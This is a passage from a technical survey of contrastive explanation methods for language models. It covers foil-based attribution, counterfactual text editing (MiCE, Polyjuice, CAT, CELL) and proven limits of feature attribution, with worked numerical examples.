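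Real models do not simply add up the contributions of each word, so shared evidence may not cancel completely. For example, "dog" might favour "barking" over "crying" only when a word like "from" requires a verb in "-ing". Erasing "from" would then also close the gap between "barking" and "crying", so contrastive erasure would correctly give "from" a positive score, because the gap depends on it.

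### When the contrast adds something

For many methods, the contrastive map is exactly the target's ordinary map minus the foil's. This is true of gradient times input and erasure, as the formulas show, of Integrated Gradients because of its linearity axiom, and of Shapley values because they are averages of differences in f. It is also true of LRP as long as the rules for passing relevance back don't depend on the output. Computing the contrastive map is still useful because the difference is hard to see by comparing the two ordinary maps. Two maps that are both darkest at "from" look alike, even if "dog" has a score of 2 in one and 0.5 in the other.

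With the gradient norm, subtracting the foil's score from the target's does not give the contrastive score. Suppose embeddings have two entries, and the gradient for "dog" is (3, 4) for the target and (3, −4) for the foil. Both gradients have an L1 norm of 7, so the difference between the scores is 0. The contrastive gradient is (0, 8), which gives a score of 8. Changing the second entry would move the model's outputs for the target and foil in opposite directions, but the ordinary norms don't show this because they ignore sign.

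For the methods that do subtract the foil's map from the target's, the contrast can reorder the tokens only if the foil's map is more than a scaled-down copy of the target's. If the foil's map is k times the target's, the contrastive map is (1 − k) times the target's, which ranks the tokens in the same order for any k below 1.

A classifier with two labels usually fails this condition. If its logits are opposites, F = −T, then k is −1 and the contrastive map is the ordinary one doubled. Training makes this likely because each step changes the last layer's weights for the two labels by equal and opposite amounts. If the weights start near zero, the two sets therefore stay nearly opposite.

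In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) found a correlation above 0.99 between ordinary and contrastive LRP maps for a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They suggest that with two labels, LRP already treats evidence for one as evidence against the other.

They also trained RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, each in three sizes, to sort biographies into five medical occupations. The rank correlation between the two kinds of map was 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. Only T5 generated its answer as text, which makes it the closest of the three to ordinary language modelling. With eight classes of animal, the correlation for RoBERTa was even higher, at 0.97 to 0.99, so the number of labels isn't what matters most.

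Eberle and colleagues also found that the two maps were more alike when the model's confidence in its answer was higher, which fits the condition on k. When confidence is high, the text probably contains little support for the runner-up, so subtracting the runner-up's map changes little. The contrast matters most when the same words support both answers, which is also when people are most likely to want an explanation.

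### Probabilities already contain a contrast

"From" can also vanish from the map without anyone naming a foil. The log-probability of the target is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax sum:

log p(target) = T − log Σ exp(z(w))

The gradient of the last term is the average of all the words' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. Since the probabilities sum to 1, one can rearrange the result as

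∇ log p(target) = Σ p(w) × [∇T − ∇z(w)]

The bracketed expression is the contrastive gradient with w as the foil. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore a sum of the contrasts with every other word in the vocabulary, each weighted by that word's probability.

In the linear model, the probabilities are 0.736 for "barking", 0.164 for "crying" and 0.100 for "walking". Weighting the contrasts with "crying" and "walking" by those words' probabilities and adding them gives scores of about 0.15 for "stop", 0.30 for "dog" and 0 for "from", so "dog" now ranks first and the uninformative "from" no longer counts.

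If contrastive maps do better than ordinary maps of the logit, part of the gain may come from removing evidence that all the words share. The log-probability also removes this evidence, so one would have to compare contrastive maps with maps of the log-probability to find out what naming the foil contributes.

Naming a foil does add information, because a map of the log-probability blends the reasons for predicting a word over each of its alternatives. The map for "barking" doesn't show that the model predicted it over "crying" because of "dog" and over "walking" mainly because of "stop". The blend is also hard to interpret when the vocabulary contains near-synonyms, since, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, words with the same meaning often compete for probability. If "yapping" is the most likely alternative to "barking", most of the map explains why the model predicted one word for the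 noise over another.

Log-probability scores also shrink as the model becomes more certain, because the weights on the other words add up to only 1 − p(target), which is 0.001 when the target's probability is 99.9%. A difference between two logits doesn't shrink in this way, so naming a foil avoids the saturation that softmax causes, but not saturation inside the network.

Wang and Wang compared three ways of contrasting a class with its rivals in image classifiers: subtracting the average of the other classes' maps, subtracting only the runner-up's map, or subtracting an average of the other maps weighted by softmax probability. In one photograph, a classifier gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221. An ordinary map of the albatross logit marked some areas as evidence against the albatross. Blurring those areas should have made "albatross" more likely,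 but its probability fell to 0.013. Blurring areas chosen with the probability-weighted contrast instead raised it to 0.835.

In a test with 200 bird species, subtracting the average hardly changed the maps, because the other species' evidence mostly cancelled out. Subtracting the runner-up made the maps of the two most likely species exact negatives of each other, with no information about the third. In one picture, the bird's head supported the most likely species but supported the third even more, and only the weighted contrast showed this. Eriksson and colleagues also saw both of these effects from subtracting the average and the runner-up. But in their tests, altering images along the runner-up contrast raised the target's probability and the classifier's accuracy, as the weighted contrast did, so a single foil can be enough.

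Wang and Wang also complain that popular software often applies Integrated Gradients to logits, although they regard it as a method for explaining probabilities.

The identity holds only for gradients, which describe very small changes. Suppose the linear model has a fourth word, "bark", to which "stop" adds 1, "dog" adds 2 and "from" adds −2. Its logit is 1 and its probability is about 0.2%. Gradient times input on the log-probability of "barking" gives "from" a score of only 0.01, because "bark" has almost no weight. But erasing "from" makes "bark" and "barking" tie with logits of 3, which lowers the log-probability of "barking" by 0.55. Erasing "dog" lowers it by 0.49 and erasing "stop" by 0.30, so "from" comes first again. The gradient reflects only the rivals "barking" has in the actual sentence, while erasure also reflects those it would have without "from".

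Subtracting logits is safer than subtracting probabilities, because a difference in probabilities can also depend on words outside the contrast. Subtracting log-probabilities gives the same result as subtracting logits, since both log-probabilities contain the same softmax sum, which cancels. But if one applies gradient times input to the probability of "barking" minus the probability of "crying", "stop" gets a score of about 0.09, although it adds exactly 1 to both logits. This happens because "stop" takes probability away from a third word, "walking", and "barking" gets a larger share of it than "crying" does.

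### Foils and baselines

A foil is another output for the same input, while a baseline is another input. A contrastive version of Integrated Gradients needs both. If x is the sentence and x′ is the baseline, its scores add up to

[T(x) − F(x)] − [T(x′) − F(x′)]

so they explain how the target's lead over the foil on the real sentence differs from its lead on the baseline.

Naming a foil can make the choice of baseline matter less. Suppose again that the logit of "barking" is 6 on the real sentence, −1 on all-zero embeddings and 2 on end-of-text tokens, so its ordinary scores add up to 7 with the first baseline and 4 with the second. If the logit of "crying" is 4, −2 and 1 on the same three inputs, "barking" leads by 2 on the real sentence and by 1 on each baseline, so the contrastive scores add up to 1 with either baseline. But if the logit of "crying" on end-of-text tokens were 3, the contrastive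 scores would add up to 3 with that baseline, because the subtraction removes only the part of the baseline's effect that the two words share.

Some methods with "contrast" in their names contrast only inputs. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) explains a text classifier by comparing its activations on the input with its activations on reference texts from other classes. These texts serve as a more natural baseline than a row of zeros.

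*Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts a language model's internal vectors for one text from those for a matched text, then applies the unembedding matrix to the difference to see which words it promotes. For "hot dog" minus "cold dog", food words such as "fried" and "crispy" appeared from layer 8 onwards. Reversing the subtraction gave animal words.

The second input is just as easy to choose badly. *Contrastive Projection* recommends giving both texts the same opening and the same current token, so that the difference reflects their content rather than just a different word at that position. Even then, the result holds only for that pair of texts.

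### The direction between two classes

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, made text classifiers contrastive a year before Yin and Neubig did the same for language models. A classifier first turns the text into a vector h, and its last layer multiplies h by one row of weights for each class. The difference between the target's row and the foil's row gives a direction

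u = w(target) − w(foil)

The model prefers the target to the foil exactly when u · h is positive. Any part of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both logits, so it has no influence on the choice between them. Jacovi and colleagues discard it by projecting h onto u:

C(h) = u (u · h) / (u · u)

They then change something and see how the choice moves. They can replace words with a mask token, or remove a whole concept, such as gender, from h. To remove a concept, they repeatedly find directions in h that predict it and delete them, until no linear method can recover it. If p stands for the probabilities before the change and q for those after it, the effect is

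δ = p(target) / [p(target) + p(foil)] − q(target) / [q(target) + q(foil)]

For single words, this method is nearly the same as contrastive erasure. The fraction p(target) / [p(target) + p(foil)] depends only on T − F, and projecting h onto u leaves T − F unchanged, so δ would be the same without the projection. For a masked word, δ is the fall in the target's lead over the foil, converted from logits to a probability between two options. The method's advantage is that it can also measure the effect of a concept that isn't tied to any one word.

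Jacovi and colleagues first studied natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Models are known to favour "entailment" when all the content words of the second sentence also occur in the first. Removing this overlap from the model's vector had an effect of 0.433 on the choice of entailment over neutral, but only 0.006 on the choice of entailment over contradiction. Overlap was therefore evidence for entailment over neutral but not over contradiction. An ordinary attribution would not show this difference, because it would give overlap a single score.

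The training data probably explain the pattern. In the dataset, about 64% of the examples with full overlap are entailments and 30% are contradictions, but only 7% are neutral. Negation had a similar one-sided effect. When the researchers rewrote second sentences to include a negation without changing their meaning, the negation favored contradiction over entailment (0.195) much more than over neutral (0.051).

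Their other dataset consists of short biographies with 27 occupations. Removing gender from the model's vector had the largest effect on the choice of "paralegal" over "attorney", at 0.804. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. The next largest effect, on "professor" over "teacher", was 0.225. The model seems to use gender mostly to separate occupations whose biographies are otherwise similar.

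The same pair ranked first when names and pronouns were masked, but the average effect was only about 0.105. The gap may arise because other words in a biography also reveal gender, or because removing the gender direction removes too much. When nearly all paralegals in the data are women, a direction that predicts gender also helps to predict "paralegal", and deleting it could remove legitimate information about the job. The true influence of gender may well be smaller than 0.804.

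Jacovi and colleagues also looked at a model's mistakes on inference questions, using each of the other labels as the foil. The word that mattered most without a foil was usually also the top word for one of the foils, often the correct label. They suggest that an ordinary explanation may be a contrastive one with a hidden foil. If so, readers can't tell from an ordinary attribution map which foil it reflects.

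### Choosing a foil

Sometimes the question determines the foil. When a model has made a mistake, the correct answer is a natural foil. In other cases the choice is open, and a poor foil can spoil the explanation in several ways.

With an unrelated foil, the contrastive map ranks the words as the ordinary map does. Suppose that in the linear model "stop", "dog" and "from" add 0, −0.5 and −1 to the score of "banana". The map for "barking" rather than "banana" is then (1, 2.5, 5), and "from" is first again. The map is correct, but nobody would ask for this comparison. As Wang and Wang say of food pictures, people want to know why a classifier chose apple pie over bread pudding, not over Greek salad.

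Jacovi and colleagues found the same thing in a real model. They kept only the part of the vector that separates two occupations and measured how much the model's probabilities for all 27 occupations changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. For biographies that the model had labelled "attorney", the change was 2.195 when the foil was "paralegal" but only 0.528 when it was "DJ". The direction that separates attorneys from DJs contains most of the information that makes the model answer "attorney" at all, so using "DJ" as the foil adds little to an explanation without one.

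A foil can also be too similar to the predicted word. Suppose "stop", "dog" and "from" add 1, 2 and 4 to the score of "barking", and 1, 1.9 and 4 to the score of "yapping". Subtracting the second set from the first gives (0, 0.1, 0) as the map for "barking" rather than "yapping". If an attribution method overestimated the effect of "stop" on "barking" by 0.2, "stop" would look like the main reason. This is a risk of always using the second most likely word as the foil, because that word is often a synonym of the prediction.

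Yin and Neubig chose some of their word pairs by how easily the model confused them. For words a and b, they went through a collection of text, added up the probability the model gave to b wherever the text had a, and divided by the number of sentences. They did the same with a and b swapped and used the smaller result as the pair's score. Taking the smaller result excludes pairs in which the model often gives a common word high probability in place of a rare one but rarely does the reverse. High-scoring pairs are therefore ones the model confuses in both directions, though they can include synonyms.

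Tokenization can also leave nothing to contrast at the first step. If the vocabulary splits "barking" into "bark" and "ing", for example, then "barking" and "bark" start with the same token. Comparing the log-probabilities of whole phrases is an alternative, but after the first token that differs, the model is predicting from two different texts, so the softmax sums no longer cancel and words in neither phrase start to affect the scores.

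A target word can have tens of thousands of possible foils, but Yin and Neubig's analysis with 10,000 foils suggests that there are far fewer distinct explanations. For each of a set of common target words, they took 500 sentences from Wikipedia, computed GPT-2's contrastive maps against every foil, and grouped the foils with similar maps. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other female forms. For "page", one group consisted of plural nouns. "Black" had one group made up mostly of colours and another of words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "English".

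The two groups for "black" correspond to two meanings of the word, so a foil from each would give a reader two different and useful explanations. The groups are not always this clear. For the target "man", the group that Yin and Neubig present as inanimate nouns includes "mouse" and "fish". They also chose which examples to show, so those examples may not be typical. Still, trying one foil from each of a few groups seems more sensible than relying on a single foil or computing thousands of maps.

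Within a group, the exact choice of foil may not matter much. Tan and colleagues took 12 mistakes by language models and replaced the foil in each with three plausible alternatives. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same. The sample is small, and the alternatives were presumably all attempts to correct the same mistake, so they amounted to much the same question. Attributions should agree less when the foils amount to different questions, as with "crying" and "walking".

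## Contrastive explanations that rewrite the input

Contrastive attribution scores the words already in a text, and the model never actually has to produce the foil. A counterfactual edit changes the text until it does, and the reader then sees both texts and both outputs. El Zini and Awad (2022), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, write the search for such an edit as an optimization problem. Given a text x and a foil, find the text x′ that minimizes

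d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = foil

where f(x′) is now the model's prediction for x′, and d is a distance such as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced.

Rewriting the input fits Lipton's Difference Condition better than attribution does. The edited text is a second actual case to compare with the original, as Lipton compares Jones with Smith, and the edit is the only difference between the two texts. An edit can also add words. El Zini and Awad point out that highlighting covers only the words in the input, although the absence of a word may have decided the prediction.

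### One edit from start to finish

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives an example from a set of multiple-choice reading questions. The passage is a letter to Ann, and the question is how she and her children are going to Linda's home. The writer promises to "meet you at the train station", and the model answers "by train".

To explain why the model did not answer "on foot", MiCE edits the letter so that the promised meeting is "at your home on foot". MiCE also changes "Our town is small" to "Our house is small". Given the edited letter, the model answers "on foot".

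This is a direct causal test. The model processed both letters, so we know the edit as a whole changes the answer. But the edit removes the train station, adds the words of the other answer and turns a town into a house, and the test doesn't show which of these changes mattered. As with the weeping dog in the cartoon, the added words alone might have been enough. A developer could find out by making the changes one at a time.

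Ross and colleagues say one might want an edit to be strictly minimal, meaning that no part of it would produce the foil by itself. Their method can't guarantee this because its search takes too much computation.

### How MiCE searches

MiCE uses a second model, the editor, to keep the altered text fluent. Ross and colleagues chose T5, which can fill gaps in a text, and first trained it on the classifier's training data. They masked the 20% to 55% of tokens with the highest gradient norms for a text's label, put the label in front of the text, and trained T5 to restore the missing words, so the editor learned which words go with which label.

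The second stage produces the explanation:

1. Mask some of the highest-scoring words in the text to be explained.
2. Put the foil in front of the text and let the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways.
3. Run the classifier on each result.
4. Repeat with more or fewer words masked, using a binary search to find a small share that still produces the foil.

If no edit succeeds, MiCE keeps the three most promising texts and edits them again, for up to three rounds. With four masking levels, each later round takes 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 forward passes of the classifier. An edit to a film review of about 230 tokens took about 15 seconds.

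Ross and colleagues also tried two other versions of the editor, one trained on randomly masked words and one that used T5 without extra training. Each cell below gives the share of texts for which MiCE changed the model's prediction to the foil, then the average edit size as a share of the original's words.

| Version of MiCE | Film reviews | Newsgroup topics | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
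| Gradient masking | 100%, 17% | 99%, 26% | 92%, 33% |
| Random masking | 100%, 26% | 97%, 38% | 80%, 44% |
| No extra training | 99.5%, 36% | 94%, 42% | not tested |

Nearly every version can flip the model's prediction for a film review, so the flip rate alone is a poor sign of quality. The versions differ mainly in how much text they have to change.

MiCE still depends on an ordinary attribution, based on the gradient of a single label's logit, to choose where to edit. But a bad attribution does less harm here than in an attribution map, where the reader has no way to notice that the wrong word is highlighted. Any edit that MiCE returns does change the prediction, and masking the wrong words only makes the edit larger or causes the search to fail. An editor can therefore also be used to grade attribution methods.

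### Rewrites without a foil

Polyjuice, a 2021 method by Wu and colleagues, guides its rewrites by type of change rather than by a foil. Its generator is GPT-2 fine-tuned on existing pairs of original and altered sentences. The user can pick one of eight control codes, which *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists as negation, quantifier, lexical, resemantic, insert, delete, restructure and shuffle. For "The dog barked at two visitors", the negation code might produce "The dog did not bark at two visitors", and the quantifier code "The dog barked at every visitor". The user can also blank out the part to be rewritten.

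The generator produces rewrites without using the model being explained. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes, one has to run that model on the rewrites afterwards and keep those that change its prediction most. For this reason, the survey finds it somewhat questionable whether the method is properly grounded in the model. The changes in prediction found by filtering are as real as those found by a targeted search, but filtering can only select from what the generator wrote, so a prediction that depends on something else will go unexplained.

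The survey also reports that people could not predict how a model would behave on Polyjuice's rewrites. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that the rewrites expose weaknesses people don't expect.

*TIGTEC* (2023) objects that Polyjuice needs example pairs for training, which don't exist for every classification task. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) used Polyjuice to alter references to sensitive attributes and had to delete leftover placeholder words from some of the outputs.

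### Many edits for one prediction

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits of 76 film reviews. People had already rewritten the reviews to reverse their verdicts, and the study used only reviews for which the human edit also flipped the classifier's prediction. The edits were similar in size, with people changing 15% of the words and MiCE changing 18%, but on average MiCE changed only 30% of the words that people had changed. Two largely different edits can therefore flip the same prediction, so neither is the only explanation for it.

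One response is to look for patterns across many edits. MiCE turned one glowing film review negative by changing little more than its rating, from 7/10 to 4/10. Ross and colleagues suspected a shortcut and examined 902 edits that each changed at most 5% of a review. When the foil was "positive", MiCE removed low ratings and inserted high ones far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict, and it did the reverse when the foil was "negative". This pattern is much better evidence of a shortcut than the single edit, which could reflect a quirk of one review.

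Another response is to choose among the edits. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) discusses the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says", which a classifier labels as science and technology. Replacing "technologies" with "jobs" changes the label to business, as does replacing "time" with "investment". The paper considers the second edit less informative because "technologies" is still there and the nature of the sentence has hardly changed. Preferring the edit that makes more sense to people favors plausibility, but the second edit could reveal more about the classifier, since it shows that one financial word can outweigh "technologies".

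Their method, CAT, builds this preference into the search. It uses 42 attribute classifiers, which are separate models that recognize topics such as medicine, politics or hockey, and picks the edit with the highest value of

A − β × N + λ × C + η × L − ν × D

A is the largest change in any topic's score, and N is the number of topics whose scores change by more than a threshold. C is the highest score of any label other than the original on the edited text, minus the original label's score on the original text. L measures fluency, D is the number of word changes, and the Greek letters are weights. The formula favours an edit that clearly changes a few topics.

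CAT uses Integrated Gradients to find the places to edit, so it also depends on attribution. Another language model, BERT, proposes the new words. The user doesn't name a foil, because CAT accepts whichever other label it reaches. On 500 test texts from each of four datasets, CAT always changed the label. For news headlines, it altered 19% of the words, compared with 42% for MiCE.

CAT also shows the reader which topics changed. When it turned "New Human Species Discovered" into "New Human Species influenza", the label changed from science and technology to world news, and CAT's explanation listed more medicine and less cryptography. The increase in medicine makes sense, but the decrease in cryptography shows how the attribute classifiers responded to the new word, and there is no reason to think that the news classifier represents cryptography at all.

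Chemmengath and colleagues tested CAT in two studies with 37 and 38 volunteers, who had backgrounds in data science, engineering and business analytics. The volunteers saw a headline, an edited version and the classifier's label for the edited version, and had to pick the label the classifier gave the original. In the first study, they did better with CAT than with GYC, an earlier method. In the second, they did better with CAT than with MiCE, though MiCE was a much stronger competitor than GYC. Volunteers in both studies rated CAT's explanations higher.

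But in the first study, a version of CAT without topics also clearly beat GYC, so the topics cannot account for all of CAT's advantage. Neither study included headlines without an explanation, and people can make a decent guess at the label of a headline like "HP Moves Deeper Into Consumer Electronics" just by reading it. So the results rank the methods, but they don't show that any of the edits helped people understand the classifier.

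### Are the edited texts realistic and stable?

An edit that flips a prediction can produce text that nobody would write, or it can change considerably when the original is reworded slightly. El Zini and Awad tested Polyjuice and MiCE for such problems on 977 restaurant reviews by measuring distances between GPT-2's embeddings of whole texts.

Their first property is proximity, which is meant to capture whether an edited text resembles real texts with the foil's label. One of their measures is

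P(x′) = d(x, x′) / min d(x, r)

where r runs over real reviews with the foil's label. Polyjuice mostly scored below 0.2, and MiCE tended to score higher. El Zini and Awad treat the higher scores as better, but this is hard to accept. By the formula, a high score means that the edit moved far from the original, and the distance between the edit and real reviews doesn't appear in it at all.

Their other, more useful measure counts how many edited texts are outliers among real reviews with the foil's label, judged by their k nearest neighbours. When k was very small, many edited texts were outliers, especially Polyjuice's. At moderate values of k, almost none of Polyjuice's were outliers, but some of MiCE's still were.

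Connectedness measures whether a chain of small steps links the edited text to a real one, with the predicted label staying the same at every step. An unconnected edit may lie in an isolated region where the classifier predicts the foil for no good reason. Under the strictest setting, only about half of the edits from either method were connected. The share rose as El Zini and Awad loosened the requirement, particularly for Polyjuice.

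Stability requires similar inputs to get similar edits, so the ratio

d(x′₁, x′₂) / d(x₁, x₂)

should stay small for nearby inputs x₁ and x₂. For both methods, the distance between edits grew roughly in line with the distance between inputs, with less scatter for Polyjuice. El Zini and Awad then altered reviews while trying to preserve their meaning. In a sample of 300, Polyjuice's edits changed less than MiCE's. The alterations also made MiCE's edits less like real reviews, but left connectedness unaffected for both methods.

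El Zini and Awad present all three properties as parts of faithfulness, but none of them measures whether an edit reflects what the classifier relied on. Stability may even make Polyjuice look more faithful than it is, because its generator doesn't use the classifier and so can produce similar rewrites for similar reviews however erratically the classifier behaves.

### When there is no label to flip

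A chatbot's response has no label to flip, and almost any change to the prompt will alter some of the response's wording. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) therefore replaces the flip with a scoring function that compares the responses to the original and edited prompts. CELL looks for a small edit that pushes the score past a threshold. The score might measure whether the new response contradicts the original or is less preferable.

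The choice of score determines what the explanation is about. Suppose a chatbot suggests a zoo for a family's weekend trip but a vineyard for a couple's. A score based on shared words would count this as a large difference, but a contradiction score might not, since both suggestions can be good. The score serves as the foil, though it specifies a kind of alternative rather than a particular response. It usually comes from another model, which can make mistakes. If the chatbot picks its words at random, its response may also change even when the prompt doesn't, so one has to fix the random choices or run each prompt several times.

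CELL only needs to send prompts and read responses, so it also works on models whose internals are secret. Without gradients, it has to find the important parts of the prompt by trial. The simpler of Luss and colleagues' two search methods is myopic: it makes the best single edit at each step. This takes many calls to the model. If it tried one replacement for each word of a 50-word prompt, it would need 50 calls for the first edit and another 49 for the second, and each call generates a whole response.

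The budgeted method fixes the number of calls in advance and divides them between new places to edit and edits that already score well. The number of calls therefore stops growing with prompt length once it reaches the budget. However, the method searches longer prompts more sparsely, so it is more likely to miss a smaller edit.

### What the editor leaves out

All of these methods show only edits that their editor proposed. If a film-review classifier reacted to a stray double space, MiCE would probably never reveal it, because its editor, T5, generates text like its training data. Chemmengath and colleagues acknowledge that CAT may miss smaller edits than the ones it finds. Dropping the requirement for natural text would widen the search, but it would also make the search more likely to find adversarial examples, which are small changes that make a model err without altering the text's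 meaning.

Newer methods, such as FIZLE from 2024, often prompt a general-purpose language model for the edit instead of using a specially trained editor. Some include the most highly attributed words in the prompt, and their edits tend to be better when the attributions are more faithful, so these methods still depend on attribution. As of 2025, even the best generators did poorly on texts from specialist fields. Comparing the methods is difficult because, as *CEval* (2024) points out, studies have used different datasets, measures and baselines.

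A more capable editor doesn't remove the bias either. When asked for a negative version of a review, it will write what negative reviews usually contain, whether or not the classifier relies on those words. Running the classifier on the new version shows only that the rewrite as a whole changes the prediction.

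## What has been proved about the limits of attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that attribution scores can fail completely as a guide to how a model would respond to a changed input. The proof covers any method that is both complete and linear, which includes Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Readers often use attribution maps to make such predictions. If "dog" has a high score for "barking", they expect weakening or replacing "dog" to make "barking" less likely. A counterfactual edit tests this directly by running the model on a second text.

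### The same score for different behaviour

To see why, suppose a model has a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. There is only one score, so completeness requires it to equal the change in the output from the baseline to the input.

| Output as a function of x | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
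| 2x up to x = 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − 2x | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The first three functions all score 1. But raising x slightly above 1 would increase the output of the first, decrease the output of the second and leave the third unchanged. The last function scores 0, although its output is the most sensitive of the four at the actual input.

If someone has to judge from a score of 1 alone whether the output is rising or falling at the input, any rule they use gives the answer "rising" with the same probability p for both functions. The rule is therefore right with probability p for one function and 1 − p for the other, which is no better than tossing a weighted coin.

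The theorem generalizes this. Let Sens be the probability that a rule detects some behaviour in a model that has it, and Spec the probability that it reports nothing in a model that lacks it, each for the model on which the rule does worst. For any rule that sees only the scores of a complete and linear method,

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

Random guessing already achieves Spec = 1 − Sens, so no rule can beat it on both counts.

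Real models have many inputs, and completeness fixes only the total of their scores. If a model adds up a separate function of each input, linearity makes its map the sum of the maps for those functions. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give an input a score of zero for any function that ignores it, so its score in the full model is the rise in its own function. The table therefore applies to each input separately. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the result to groups of features, so scoring whole sentences instead of tokens doesn't avoid the problem.

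The example depends on two conditions. First, the class of possible models must include nonlinear ones. If every possible model were a straight line, we could infer the slope from a score of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues require only a "moderately rich" class of models, and neural networks easily qualify. Second, the question must be about behaviour near the input, with the baseline further away. If the baseline were 0.99, the score would in effect measure the local slope.

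Three common uses of attribution meet these conditions. One is describing how the model behaves near an input, as above. Another is recourse, which means telling people what to change to get a different decision. If x were an applicant's income and the model were the second function, a score of 1 would suggest that earning more helps, when it would hurt. The third is checking whether a model relies on spurious features, such as a reviewer's name in a film review. The last function shows that a model can rely on a feature even when that feature's score is 0.

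Shapley values and Integrated Gradients don't determine what would happen to "barking" if "puppy" replaced "dog" in a sentence. Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs for versions of the sentence with some tokens masked, and none of these contains "puppy". Integrated Gradients depends only on the model's behavior along the line between the baseline and the original sentence. Two models could agree on everything either method uses and still respond quite differently to "puppy". We can reasonably expect a well-trained model to treat "puppy" much like "dog", but that expectation comes from our knowledge of trained models, not from the scores.

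The theorem covers Integrated Gradients because that method has both completeness and linearity. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, therefore misreport the theorem when they describe it as proof that the two properties cannot coexist. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also misreports it, as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

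The theorem also does not prove that any particular map of any particular model is wrong. For each of the first three functions, a score of 1 is the correct difference between the output at 1 and the output at 0. It fails only as an answer to a different question. Sens and Spec also describe the worst case, and the worst model in a rich class may be much stranger than any that training produces. A method could therefore fail the theorem's test and still be informative about most real models. Experiments have to settle whether it is. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on tabular data and images gave results close to random guessing, but they did not test text models.

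### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. They show that this simple approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. In the example, one more run at x = 1.1 is enough, because the first function gives 1.1, the second 0.9 and the third 1. To learn the effect of "puppy", one can put it in the sentence and read the logits.

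The counterfactual edits of MiCE and CAT already query the model directly in this way, which is an advantage over an attribution map. But each edit shows only how the model responds to that edit, and even trying every combination would not settle a question as vague as "how does the model use these words together?"

Some attribution methods fall outside the theorem because they lack one of the two properties. The plain gradient is linear but not complete, and in the example it gives the right answer about direction, since it is the slope. But saturation makes it 0 for the third function. Erasure isn't complete in general either. With a single input, though, it computes the same difference as Integrated Gradients and gives the first three functions a score of 1, so escaping the premises of the theorem is no guarantee of passing its test. (Integrated Gradients can also miss completeness in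 practice, as *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) found on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. But an error in the total does not supply the missing information.)

### Naming a foil does not get around the theorem

A method that is complete and linear remains so when it explains T − F, the target's logit minus the foil's. Since a network can vary the two logits separately, their difference can be any function that a single logit can be. The theorem should therefore also apply to contrastive Integrated Gradients and contrastive Shapley values. This is a simple inference from the theorem, not part of its statement, and an example supports it.

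Suppose two models each have one input, x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The foil's output is F = x in both models. The target's output is T = 2x in the first, while in the second it rises as 4x until x = 0.5 and then stays at 2. In both models, the input's ordinary attribution score is 2 for the target and 1 for the foil, and its contrastive score is 1. But if x rises above 1, the target's lead grows in the first model and shrinks in the second, where the foil catches up at x = 2. Because the scores are the same in both models, someone who wants to make the model switch to the foil can't tell from them whether raising x would help.

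So naming a foil adds no information about what the model would do if the input were a little different.

One can also put the contrast in the baseline. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) compares an input with counterfactual inputs, for which the model makes a different decision. The method differs from ordinary SHAP, a popular implementation of Shapley values, only in these comparison inputs. It keeps SHAP's "local accuracy", another name for completeness. Once the comparison inputs are fixed, the method is also linear, so its scores have the same limitation as before.

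However, someone had to query the model to find those counterfactual inputs. If the nearest input with a different decision has a higher x, that alone gives some information about which way to change x, whatever the attribution scores are. A user would benefit from looking at the counterfactual inputs as well as the attributions computed from them.

### When equally good models disagree

The theorem that Caraker and colleagues prove themselves is about retraining. Suppose "dreadful" and "awful" nearly always appear together in a set of film reviews. A classifier can learn to rely mainly on either word and be equally accurate. Now someone wants a single ranking of words by importance, averaged over the whole dataset. Caraker and colleagues would like such a ranking to have three properties:

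- It is faithful if it places one word above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of Integrated Gradients.)

They assume what they call the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and some other model scores the second higher. The proof then takes four lines:

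1. Choose one model that scores "dreadful" above "awful" and another that does the reverse.
2. A complete ranking must decide the pair, so say it puts "dreadful" first.
3. A stable ranking must also put "dreadful" first for the second model.
4. A faithful ranking must put "awful" first for the second model, which is a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, but some of their other results, such as how far scores diverge in particular kinds of model, rest on up to 16 additional axioms. The translation into Lean exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of those axioms.

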